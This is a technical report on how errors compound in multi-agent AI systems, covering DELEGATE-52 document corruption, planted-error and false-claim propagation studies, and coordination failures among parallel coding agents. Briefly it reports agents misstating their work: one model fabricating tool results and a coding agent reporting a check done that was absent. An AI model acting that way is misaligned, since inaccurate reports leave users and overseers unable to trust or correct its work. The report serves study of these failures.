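The p^n estimate was too low for the final scores in these chains, but it isn't a safe lower limit for the scores along the way. A good score after one round trip is also a weak predictor of the score after ten. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten.

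### What a spot check would miss

Most of the damage came in a few large drops, which averaging smooths into a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures account for 81% to 97% of all losses, depending on the model. In other round trips, files often came through almost unchanged.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip and 38.1% had at least one by the tenth. The compounding formula applies here in its original sense, as the chance of having no critical failure. At a constant risk of 6.5% per round trip, 51% of runs would get through ten without one, but 62% did. For GPT-5.4, the formula predicts 22% and the actual share was 45%. These results again fit a mixture of fragile files that fail early and sturdier files that survive.

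Critical failures lowered Gemini's score by an average of 19.2 points across all its runs. Only 38.1% of the runs had any, so the affected runs lost about 50 points each on average. Hardly any files therefore ended near Gemini's final average of 80.9%. Most ended in good condition, and a large minority lost around half their content.

This makes occasional checks unreliable. Someone who inspects Gemini's work after the first round trip will usually find nothing seriously wrong and may stop looking. If a chain of ten round trips contains a single critical failure, a reader who compares the file before and after one randomly chosen round trip has a one-in-ten chance of picking the one where the failure occurred.

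Checking the final file is better because the damage is still there, but the reader needs the original for comparison. If 20 of a ledger's 100 entries are wrong, a reader who checks five at random has about a 32% chance of missing every error. If all the errors are in travel expenses and the reader checks only salaries, the reader will find none of them.

Laban and colleagues counted the elements in each file to separate deletion, where content is missing, from corruption, where content is present but wrong. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 94 and scores 0.80, it has lost 0.20, of which 0.06 is deletion and 0.14 is corruption. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the losses for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method understates deletion somewhat, because a model that drops five entries and invents five others leaves the count unchanged.

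A shrinking file is fairly easy to notice, but the stronger models' errors are harder to see because the file is about the right length and every entry looks plausible. Comparing a ledger's entry count and total amount before and after each edit would catch many errors, though not two payments with swapped dates.

Asking a model to compare the two versions is not very dependable. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how closely edited files matched their originals. When the files were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.47 with the scores from the domain programs. Model judges tended to overrate damaged files that still looked like the originals.

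### Was the test fair?

The tool result drew the most criticism. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Willison objected that the harness lacked a command, common in coding agents, for replacing one passage and leaving the rest of the file alone. He argued that reading a file and then writing it all out again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". He acknowledged that a model could have used Python to replace passages, and the prompt allowed either approach.

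Others on Hacker News doubted that such a command would help much. A developer of coding tools questioned whether replacing passages is more accurate than rewriting the whole file. Another commenter, who had tested both methods on code, found that current models do both well and thought harnesses use replacement mainly to save time and money. Both comments draw on experience and offer no published measurements.

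How much a better tool could help probably depends on the type of edit. Replacing a passage is ideal for correcting one amount in a ledger, but it helps little with splitting the ledger into ten files, because every entry has to move. The model can miscopy any entry it retypes, but if it writes a program to move the entries, the amounts stay intact and it only has to get the categories right. A Hacker News commenter reported a similar problem in Claude Code, where code comments disappeared when the agent moved part of a function to another file, and wanted agents to have a cut-and-paste tool.

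Adding a familiar command might not be enough either. The blog post *better models worse tools* argues that a model trained with one harness's editing tool can become so used to its exact format that it does worse with a different tool for the same job. If so, a result from one basic harness is weak evidence of how the same model would perform in the harness it was trained with.

The researchers replied in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They call DELEGATE-52 a stress test and agree that their harness doesn't represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. They say strong models lose 19% to 34% over 20 edits, which matches the range for the paper's five best models, and less than 1% for Python. The reply is reasonable, but it includes no test of a production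 system, so how much such systems reduce the damage remains unknown.

The round trip is also artificial, since few people would split a ledger only to merge it again. The score can't show which of the two edits caused a loss, and a model could score well by doing the first edit badly in a way that is easy to undo. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits. The models had attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8% of them. In 16.7% the attempt was only partial, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so some scores may be too high.

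Scores could also be too low because the model isn't told in the first instruction that a later session will have to reverse the edit. It might reasonably discard something needed only for the reversal. Laban and colleagues rewrote or deleted the faulty instructions they found among edits on which both of their trial models scored below 80%, but they could have missed flaws that caused trouble only occasionally. In real handoffs, however, agents also discard information because they don't know the next agent will need it.

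Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that DELEGATE-52 had no human baseline. People would also make mistakes if they had to retype a ledger 20 times, but with a spreadsheet they would rarely need to retype it. Without a human comparison, the scores are limited evidence about replacing human editors. The finding that a file can end up badly damaged after a series of apparently successful edits doesn't depend on that comparison.

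### Other tests and newer models

A file can also go wrong because an agent changes too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests what happens when one fact in a scientific manuscript changes and other statements depend on it. For example, if a corrected result is much smaller than the old one, a sentence calling the effect "large" may have to change. On the hardest cases, where the dependent claim doesn't repeat the figure, the best system missed about 30% of the necessary changes. A simple comparison of the two versions wouldn't reveal these errors, because the outdated sentences are the same in both.

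*WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word. Many had trouble even with single operations, and the strongest scored lower when it had to coordinate several edits in one document. Its scores aren't comparable to those from DELEGATE-52 because it used synthetic documents and didn't chain round trips, but it also found that success on single edits doesn't guarantee success on a combination.

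Laban and colleagues also tried their method on six photographs, using nine image models. No model kept more than 65% after one round trip, and the best finished at about 30%. The comparison with text is not quite fair, because a ledger can be restored exactly, while a model that has repainted a photograph in the style of Van Gogh can't recover every original detail from the painting alone.

The newest models in the DELEGATE-52 results date from early 2026. The three top-scoring models now have successors, whose scores don't seem to have been published. Those scores may well be higher, since OpenAI's best result rose from 14.7% with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 25% loss therefore applies to the early-2026 generation and isn't an estimate for current models.

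The standard for readiness is demanding, however. To keep 98% after ten round trips at a constant rate of loss, a model could lose only about 0.2% in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2% in its first round trip, about 16 times as much.

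## Planted-error experiments: how a wrong intermediate result spreads

A planted-error experiment directly measures what a single error does to later stages, whereas the DELEGATE-52 chains show how much damage builds up over many edits. Researchers put a known error into an early result, run the system, and compare the outcome with that of the same run without the error.

In the weather example, a researcher could change July's average in the analysis agent's file from 24 °C to 34 °C, then run the writer once with each version. If the writer names July as the warmest month only when given the altered file, the error affected the answer. The same change to February's average, from 4 °C to 14 °C, might reach every later agent and still leave the answer correct. Researchers can therefore count either the agents that take up an error or the extra wrong answers, and these counts can differ.

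Planted-error experiments measure what happens once an error exists, not how often agents make errors. Their results also depend on which error the researcher plants, because an absurd value is easier to catch than a plausible one.

### A model of how a claim spreads

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed single false claims through small teams of agents. (They are a different group from the one that measured what information is lost in messages between agents.) They count an agent as having adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. For example, if the claim is that a project needs version 2 of a software library, an agent that writes code for version 2 has adopted the claim even if it never repeats it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it.

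Their model borrows from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t. Let β be the chance that one message from an agent holding the claim persuades a reader, and δ the chance that an agent drops the claim between rounds. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]

where the product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it. The second covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet, and the square bracket is the chance that at least one message persuades it. With β = 0.37, one colleague who holds the claim persuades the reader 37% of the time, two do so 60% of the time, and four 84%.

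The model assumes that agents treat each repetition of a claim as a separate attempt to persuade them, even if all four colleagues got the claim from the same place. A careful reader would count the four as one source.

Xie and colleagues fit β and δ by giving one of five agents a random code word and recording which agents' outputs contained it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape.

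| Shape | Who reads whom | β | δ | Share of agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | A central agent exchanges messages with each of the others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | Each agent reads only the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Mesh | Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

A single message was least likely to persuade an agent in the mesh, but each agent in the mesh read four messages. In the chain, each agent had one source and nearly always copied it.

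The curves fit closely, but this is limited evidence for the model because each fit has two adjustable parameters and only four data points. A code word has no meaning, so the test shows that agents copy text, but not that they believe it. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs with meaningful false claims, the mean squared error was 0.029, which corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points.

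They also derive a warning sign. A claim should grow from a small start if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A), the spectral radius, is a single number that summarises how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. It is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a star of five. For a one-way chain it is 0, however long the chain, so the rule predicts that an error in a chain will never grow. Yet the code word reached 92% of the agents in their own chain. The rule detects growth through loops, and a chain has none, but each stage can still hand the error to the next. Xie and colleagues call the rule a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor. For file handoffs, which often run one way from download to analysis to report, it is the wrong tool.

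### One outdated notice in six frameworks

The main measurement used six frameworks (software kits for building teams of agents). Xie and colleagues edited the first agent's standing instructions to include a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved. They then counted the agents whose output used the notice.

| Shape | Framework | Share of agents reached | How the claim spread |
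|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | LangChain | 89.2% | One agent at a time |
| Chain | MetaGPT | 100% | One agent at a time |
| Star | LangGraph | 100% | A jump once the central agent adopted it, mostly by step 2 |
| Star | CrewAI | 100% | A jump once the central agent adopted it |
| Mesh | AutoGen | 100% | Almost at once, within three steps |
| Mesh | CAMEL | 100% | Almost at once, within three steps |

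The notice spread even in several teams that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent. This is weaker evidence against reviewers than it seems, because the notice was in an agent's instructions, which agents should normally follow. A reviewer with no other information about the data source would have had little reason to object.

How far a false claim spread seems to have depended heavily on where it was placed. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues stated false claims plainly in ordinary messages, and these rarely reached the final product, except in MetaGPT on multi-step mathematics problems, where 46.7% of the final products contained the claim. Claims worded to sound credible reached the final product far more often in most frameworks. The near-total spread in the table was therefore measured for claims in trusted instructions and doesn't generalize to every mistake an agent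 makes.

For systems with an orchestrator, the most useful comparison is between claims planted at the centre of a star and claims planted at its edge. A claim that started with the central agent reached every agent in both LangGraph and CrewAI, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The orchestrator sends its own mistakes out with every assignment, while a worker's mistake has to get past the orchestrator before it can spread to other workers.

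The worker figures are oddly low, though, because these teams had four agents and one affected worker would make 25%. In many runs, even the worker that received the claim apparently didn't use it. In LangGraph, the central agent decides which worker acts next, and it may not have called on that one. Part of the difference could therefore come from idle workers rather than from a central agent that caught the error.

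An orchestrator that never opens the files, like the MechMath Agent Team's, would be central in the network without filtering out any errors itself.

Xie and colleagues also argue that an error does more damage the later it is corrected. In their test, a correction at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of output containing the error, one at step 4 after 2.9 rounds, and one at step 6 after 3.9. These figures count errors made before the correction, so they would rise with delay almost regardless of how agents behave. It is plausible that late corrections are also less likely to succeed, because by then other files build on the mistake, but these figures don't measure that.

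### Stopping a claim between two agents

The proposed defence checks each message between agents before delivering it. It splits the message into single claims, compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and lets through those the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the defence returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a fixed number of failed rewrites, it removes the contradicted claim and sends the rest.

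Most new claims are neither supported nor contradicted, and the user chooses how many of these to verify. The lightest setting forwards them all, labelled as unverified. The balanced setting verifies only those from influential agents, such as one that summarises or decides. The strict setting verifies all of them, using a collection of reference facts and a language model.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge, using one framework for each network shape. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own output, with AGrail, which checks whole messages, and with a guard that checks only whether one agent may act after another.

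| Defence | Final product free of the claim | Free of the claim and usable | Tokens per usable product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lightest setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

The second column of percentages is the better measure of a defence, because a defence that stops every run would score 100% in the first. AGrail kept the claim out of 79% of final products mainly by preventing runs from producing a usable product, and the routing guard did much the same.

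The paper's abstract reports a success rate of at least 89%, averaged over three frameworks and three kinds of planted claim. AutoGen did better than this average. With LangGraph, the lightest setting kept the claim out in only 58.3% of runs for one kind of claim, and each of the three settings kept it out in 76.7% of runs for another. Moving from the lightest setting to the strict one nearly triples token use and raises the success rate by five points, so the lightest looks like the better choice unless an error would have very serious consequences.

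A validator can be ineffective if nobody has to act on its objections. When the strict version of the defence was changed so that it still examined every claim but no longer blocked any, only 3.1% of final products were free of the planted claim, about the same as with no defence (2.2%). The changed version also used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team.

In LangGraph, the strict setting cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the share of agents reached from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ was zero, meaning that agents that had adopted the claim didn't abandon it. Under the model, the claim would still spread, but slowly, so much longer runs might give a less favourable result.

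The defence would need more work before it could handle file handoffs. It checks the claims in messages, and a message that contains only a file path has no claims to check. The defence would have to open the file, but a year of hourly temperatures doesn't reduce to a few sentences that it could check against reference facts. A team doing new research also wouldn't have a set of reference facts like the one Xie and colleagues built for these tasks.

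### A measure that could give only one answer

Counting the agents that repeat a wrong claim doesn't measure how many answers the claim makes wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) estimated that number for single agents with tools, though the first attempt went wrong.

Earlier versions of the paper tracked a planted error through three stages: whether it had been applied, whether it had changed what the agent did, and whether the final answer was wrong. The key figure was the share of runs that went from the second stage to the third. Gurram reread the scoring code and found that the test for the second stage used the verdict on the final answer. A run counted as changed by the error because its answer was wrong, so the key figure had to be 100%.

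The second stage also selected the wrong runs. Many were included because the agent's own request to a tool was malformed and failed, in which case the planted error never took effect. The apparent rate at which agents rejected bad input was also unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 95% because it hardly ever ran a tool and made up the results instead, so errors in its requests could do no harm. Gurram withdrew these findings, along with a published propagation probability of about 0.62.

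The replacement is a paired design in which the same model does the same task twice. In one of the runs, the harness changes one argument of the first tool request after the model has written it. For example, a request for the weather in London becomes a request for Manchester, and the tool returns a valid forecast for the wrong city. The tools are simulations that always return the same result for the same request, so a program can work out the right answer and check the agent's calls and reported values against it.

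| Pairs compared | Number | Wrong without the error | Wrong with the error | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points (18.4 to 25.5) |
| Only those where a tool ran and no request failed | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points (38.4 to 51.0) |

The first row understates the effect of an error that gets through, because in 351 pairs the agent ran no tool in either run. The second row is more relevant to a designer, but the comparison is less clean because it selects pairs by what happened in the run with the error. In that row, the agents solved 277 tasks without the error and got 186 of those (about two thirds) wrong with it.

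The agents seldom recovered. Across all pairs, 286 answers turned from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never repeated the request with the correct argument. Scoring partly explains this, because the checking program marks a run as wrong if the correct request is missing, regardless of the answer. But in 135 of the 157, the answer also contained values that the correct result didn't support.

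A simple monitor for tool errors did not help, because the planted errors did not cause tool failures. It raised an alarm in 3.2% of the runs with a planted error and in 3.5% of the same tasks without one. Gurram suggests comparing each request with what the user asked for, which would catch a forecast for Manchester in a task about London. This comparison is easy for a city but much harder for a choice the user never mentioned, such as how to treat missing readings.

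When Gurram also had three language models judge the same pairs, the measured effect was 2.5 points instead of 22. The models compared answers with stored reference texts such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which describe the task but don't contain the correct temperature. Planted-error experiments need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The exact effect sizes are specific to this setup. The seven models compared were old or small, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and the harness didn't tell them which arguments each tool expected. When Gurram gave GPT-4o mini that information, its accuracy without any planted error rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Newer models in a better harness may well notice a wrong city more often. But in a team, the agent that receives the forecast as a file may never have seen the original request.

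### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of two numbers often cited in arguments about orchestrators: 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central orchestrator. Neither is a count of wrong answers, although they are usually read as the factors by which each setup multiplies errors.

The study compared five arrangements of agents on the same tasks, with matched token budgets and no planted errors. The arrangements were a single agent, independent agents whose results are combined at the end, a central orchestrator with subagents, agents that debate as equals, and a hybrid of the last two. The latest version covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research, office tasks, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. The models came from OpenAI, Google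 and Anthropic, and ranged up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The misreading began with the paper's first version, which defined error amplification as a team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's and gave values of 17.2 and 4.4. Those values can't fit that definition. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and so failed on 53.4%. The highest possible factor is therefore 1 / 0.534, or about 1.9, for a team that failed every time.

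The latest version separates two factors. The task-level factor compares wrong answers. The trace-level factor comes from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' execution records and reflects extra work, and this is the one with the values 17.2 and 4.4. The task-level factor follows from the published success rates. Independent agents succeeded 37.0% of the time and teams with an orchestrator 46.3%, so

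independent agents: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18

central orchestrator: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01

Independent agents gave about 18% more wrong answers than a single agent, while teams with an orchestrator gave about as many as the single agent. The popular account of how errors multiply is also doubtful because the independent agents exchanged no messages, so an error could not spread from one to another. It could reach the result only when the system combined their answers.

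The trace-level factor predicts little, even as a measure of extra work. In the first version, errors seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools (p = 0.007). With two more benchmarks, that estimate changed sign and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.332).

Does an orchestrator contain errors, then? Compared with independent agents it does, on average. Compared with a single agent it depends almost entirely on the task, as the four original benchmarks show:

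| Benchmark | Single agent succeeds | Team with orchestrator succeeds | Wrong answers, team ÷ single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 0.57 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 1.00 |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 1.02 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 1.66 |

The overall factor of 1.01 is an average of a large gain and a large loss. Financial questions divide into independent parts, as Anthropic's search for board members did, but in PlanCraft each action changes what the player can use for the next.

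Checking appears to help. Kim and colleagues report 22.7% fewer factual errors when agents or an orchestrator check one another's work, and 4.6% more among independent agents. With an orchestrator, agents forgot something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But the team needed about 28 turns where a single agent needed 7, on the same token budget, so each agent had fewer tokens for reasoning. The study therefore can't separate the harm caused by spreading errors from the harm caused by smaller budgets. Planting an error would make that possible.

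On BrowseComp-Plus, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents, for all three companies' models. On that benchmark at least, money was better spent on subagents that avoid mistakes than on a better orchestrator to catch them.

### Tracing a failure to its origin

A planted error has a known origin, whereas after an ordinary failure someone has to trace a bad report back to the agent and step that caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task. People read the logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems and marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Those figures are now outdated because they come from models of early 2025, but the benchmark's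 definition of a decisive step shows why the task is hard for people too.

A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In the example of the missing July readings, the download agent didn't check that the file was complete, the analysis agent didn't count the months, and the writing agent didn't check why there were only eleven. Correcting any one of these steps might have saved the report. Under this definition the download agent's step is decisive, which is reasonable, but a designer might find it easier to fix the analysis step.

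The definition also describes an experiment that the annotators didn't run. They judged from the log what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A log can show where a wrong value first appeared, and Xie and colleagues propose using their record of claims this way after the event, but a log can't show whether the outcome depended on that value. Logs can also be misleading about which component made an error. In 152 of the 157 cases where Gurram's agents never made the correct request, the agent had written the right argument and the harness had changed it. Gurram knew this because the log kept both versions; if it had kept only the executed requests, the agent would have appeared to be at fault.

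The direct test is to change the suspected step, keep the earlier steps the same, and rerun the later ones, as Zhang and colleagues did with PHREEQC.

A single re-run is not enough to show which step caused a failure, however, because agents' behavior varies from run to run. Of the 569 tasks that Gurram's agents got wrong without a planted error, they got 47 right in the run that had one, and the planted error is not a plausible reason for those successes. Someone who had "corrected" a sound step between the two runs would have seen the same change and might have blamed that step for the original failure.

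The remedy is to repeat the failed run several times with the suspected step corrected and several times unchanged. If the corrected version succeeds in 7 of 10 repeats and the unchanged version in 6 of 10, the step probably had little to do with the failure. If the unchanged version instead succeeds in none, the step is very likely a cause, though perhaps not the only one.

File handoffs make this kind of test easier to run. When each stage saves its result, an investigator can replace `readings.csv` with a corrected version and restart from the analysis without repeating the download. This only works if the original files still exist, and in many workspaces a later attempt overwrites them.

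## Coding agents in one repository: collisions and outdated files

Agents that write to the same workspace at the same time can erase one another's work or build on an outdated version of a file. Coding agents often have these problems because they usually share a repository, the directory that holds a program's files and their history. In early 2026, Cursor and Anthropic described large teams of coding agents that had these problems, and later experiments measured how much agents lose by working side by side.

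### What counts as a conflict

Whether two agents can interfere depends on which files each one reads and writes. Let R_A be the files that agent A reads and W_A the files it writes, and likewise for agent B. The agents can't interfere through files if three overlaps are empty:

W_A ∩ W_B = ∅, W_A ∩ R_B = ∅, R_A ∩ W_B = ∅

If agents A and B both write to a file, one may overwrite the other's changes. If A writes to a file that B has already read, B may be relying on an old version (an outdated read). An overlap does not always cause a conflict, because the agents may use unrelated parts of the file.

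Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, tested a case in which the agents edit different files. An invoice stores a dollar value in a field called `amount`. Agent A renames the field to `amountCents` and stores whole cents in it. Meanwhile, agent B, working from the old invoice file, writes a function in another file that adds up `amount`. No file has two writers, so the changes merge without a conflict, but B's function now reads a field that doesn't exist. It would be worse if A had kept the old name and changed only the unit, because invoices of $20, $30 and $50 would then add up to 10,000 instead of 100 without raising an error.

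With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined program worked in none of 15 runs without coordination, and in none of 15 when B received a vague warning that a teammate might be editing the file. All 15 runs worked when a planner told B about the new field in advance and fixed the order of merging. Because the planner improved both B's information and the merge order, the test can't separate their effects.

Agents can also break each other's code without changing a name or a unit. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which agent A caches the prices a program looks up and makes the existing update function clear the cached price. Agent B adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After B's function lowers a cached price from 100 to 80, the program still returns 100. A's change required every update to clear the cached price, but the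 code B read did not contain that rule.

### Locks, version checks and separate copies

Suppose two agents keep a task list in one file. Both read it, then each adds a line and saves the whole file. The later save erases the other agent's line, an error called a lost update. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) found that a file-based task tracker lost simultaneous writes, while a log that agents could only add to kept them all. Software can also merge simultaneous edits character by character, but *AgentRoom* (2026) points out that this only protects the text. If two agents insert incompatible versions of a function, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles.

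A lock lets only one agent at a time change a file or work on a task. If the agent crashes while holding the lock, the others wait forever, so designers often make locks expire. But a slow agent may not detect that its lock has expired. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes such an agent, which continues working and writes after another has taken over. The remedy is to number each period of ownership and have the destination reject writes that carry an old number.

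Optimistic writing uses no locks. If A and B both read version 7 of a file and A saves first, the file becomes version 8. B's save is still marked as based on version 7, so the harness rejects it and B has to try again from the new text. STORM, the system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies this check to every file an agent has read, not only the one it is writing. In the invoice example, STORM would reject B's function if A had already renamed the field.

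A version check can miss the conflict if B saves its function first. The invoice file is still at the version B read, so the save goes through. A then renames the field. If A has never opened B's file, nothing A has read is out of date, so the harness accepts the rename even though it breaks the program. The check only detects changes to files an agent has read, so it misses files the agent should have read but didn't. Running the tests after each save would catch this case.

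The most common arrangement gives each agent its own copy of the repository. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, later merges the copies by comparing each with the version they all started from. It reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines in different ways. The MechMath Agent Team's separate directories are stricter because no two agents ever write to the same file.

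### Cursor's long-running agents

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes attempts by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, to keep hundreds of agents working on one project for weeks. At first all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

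Agents held the lock on the shared file too long or failed to release it. Some crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents produced only as much as two or three would, because they spent most of their time waiting for it.

Cursor then replaced locks with optimistic writing, which relies on version checks and was simpler and more robust. But version checks, like locks, don't assign difficult tasks to any agent. The agents avoided those tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project kept changing without making progress.

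The next design divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start further planners for parts of the project. Each worker completes one task without talking to other workers. Lin's February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that each worker has its own copy of the repository and sends the planner a written handoff with its findings, concerns and departures from the plan. Agents organized as planners and workers spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code.

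Cursor had also added an integrator, an agent meant to control quality and resolve conflicts before work entered the project. Lin reports that it created more bottlenecks than it solved, because hundreds of workers had to send their work through that one agent. Without it, the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, which would have left a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each.

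Requiring every commit to be free of errors caused a similar bottleneck. One small mistake could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and interfered with one another's changes. Cursor chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and suggests a final repair pass before release.

This is good evidence that adding a checking role does not always help. It is weaker evidence about checking itself, because Lin gives no error rates with and without the integrator. The posts show that sending everyone's work through one integrator slowed the work, but the integrator's checks may still have found problems.

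Cursor's view has since changed. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves. In July, Lin wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that they were "bad at this" because they tended to either overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. In the newer system, a neutral agent resolves conflicts, and several reviewers examine the work from different angles. This brings back checking roles without requiring a single agent to approve everything.

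Cursor compared the old and new systems on rebuilding the database program SQLite from its manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old system had more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. These counts exaggerate the improvement, because the old system also made about 70 times as many commits per hour. The old system had roughly one conflict per commit, while the new one had at most about one for every two commits, assuming it kept a steady pace.

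The old system also produced three SQL packages, because planners that had no information about each other built the same component. Locks and merges don't prevent this duplication when the copies are in different files, and tests may not reveal it. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed the whole test suite, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Cursor now has planners record decisions in shared design documents. It changed many other things at the same time, including the version-control software, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new reviewers contributed.

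### The C compiler project

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes a smaller team at Anthropic, in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked without an orchestrator or messaging. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of that operating system.

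Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and claimed a task by writing a text file, such as `current_tasks/parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose another. Git normally rejects changes from a copy that lacks the latest commits, so the second agent has to fetch them and then finds the first agent's claim. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed its own to the shared repository and deleted its claim file.

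These files served as locks, as in Cursor's first design, but Carlini reports no similar bottleneck. One likely reason is that each file locked only one task, whereas Cursor's agents all queued for a single coordination file. Carlini also ran fewer agents. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that Claude could resolve them. This finding fits Cursor's January account better than its July one.

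Claiming tasks worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide up, but compiling the Linux kernel was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one. Working in separate copies of the repository didn't help, because the agents collided when they merged their fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in those files, and if it failed, the test could compile more of them with GCC to narrow the search. Agents now received different files and found different bugs. Some pairs of files failed only when Claude's compiler compiled both, so the agents also had to search for combinations.

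GCC thus served both to divide the work and to check it. Few projects have a finished program that already does what the new one should do, and Carlini stresses that agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are poor. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code. Cursor had found strict correctness requirements paralysing, but it had hundreds of agents and required every commit to be perfect, a stricter demand than preserving what already works. Even with these measures, Carlini's last attempts to improve the compiler frequently broke existing features.

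### Two agents against one

Neither project included a control, such as one agent doing the same work. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes one and has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same code. The features are compatible, but in 77.3% of tasks the reference solutions change overlapping code. The agents work in separate copies and can message each other. The harness then merges their changes, using a small model to settle trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features.

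Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is natural if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. But if features succeeded independently, the two-agent rate would imply 57% for three agents and 47% for four, both higher than the measured rates.

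Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines and still choose incompatible values for the same setting. In one failed run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the claim and couldn't verify it, because the file was in the first agent's copy of the repository.

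Newer models still show the gap. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents requests that seemed to come from different developers. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests change the same code in ways that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. In "complementary" tasks, the two parts must share an interface. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks, along with the cost of the contradictory tasks relative to giving one agent both requests.

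| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
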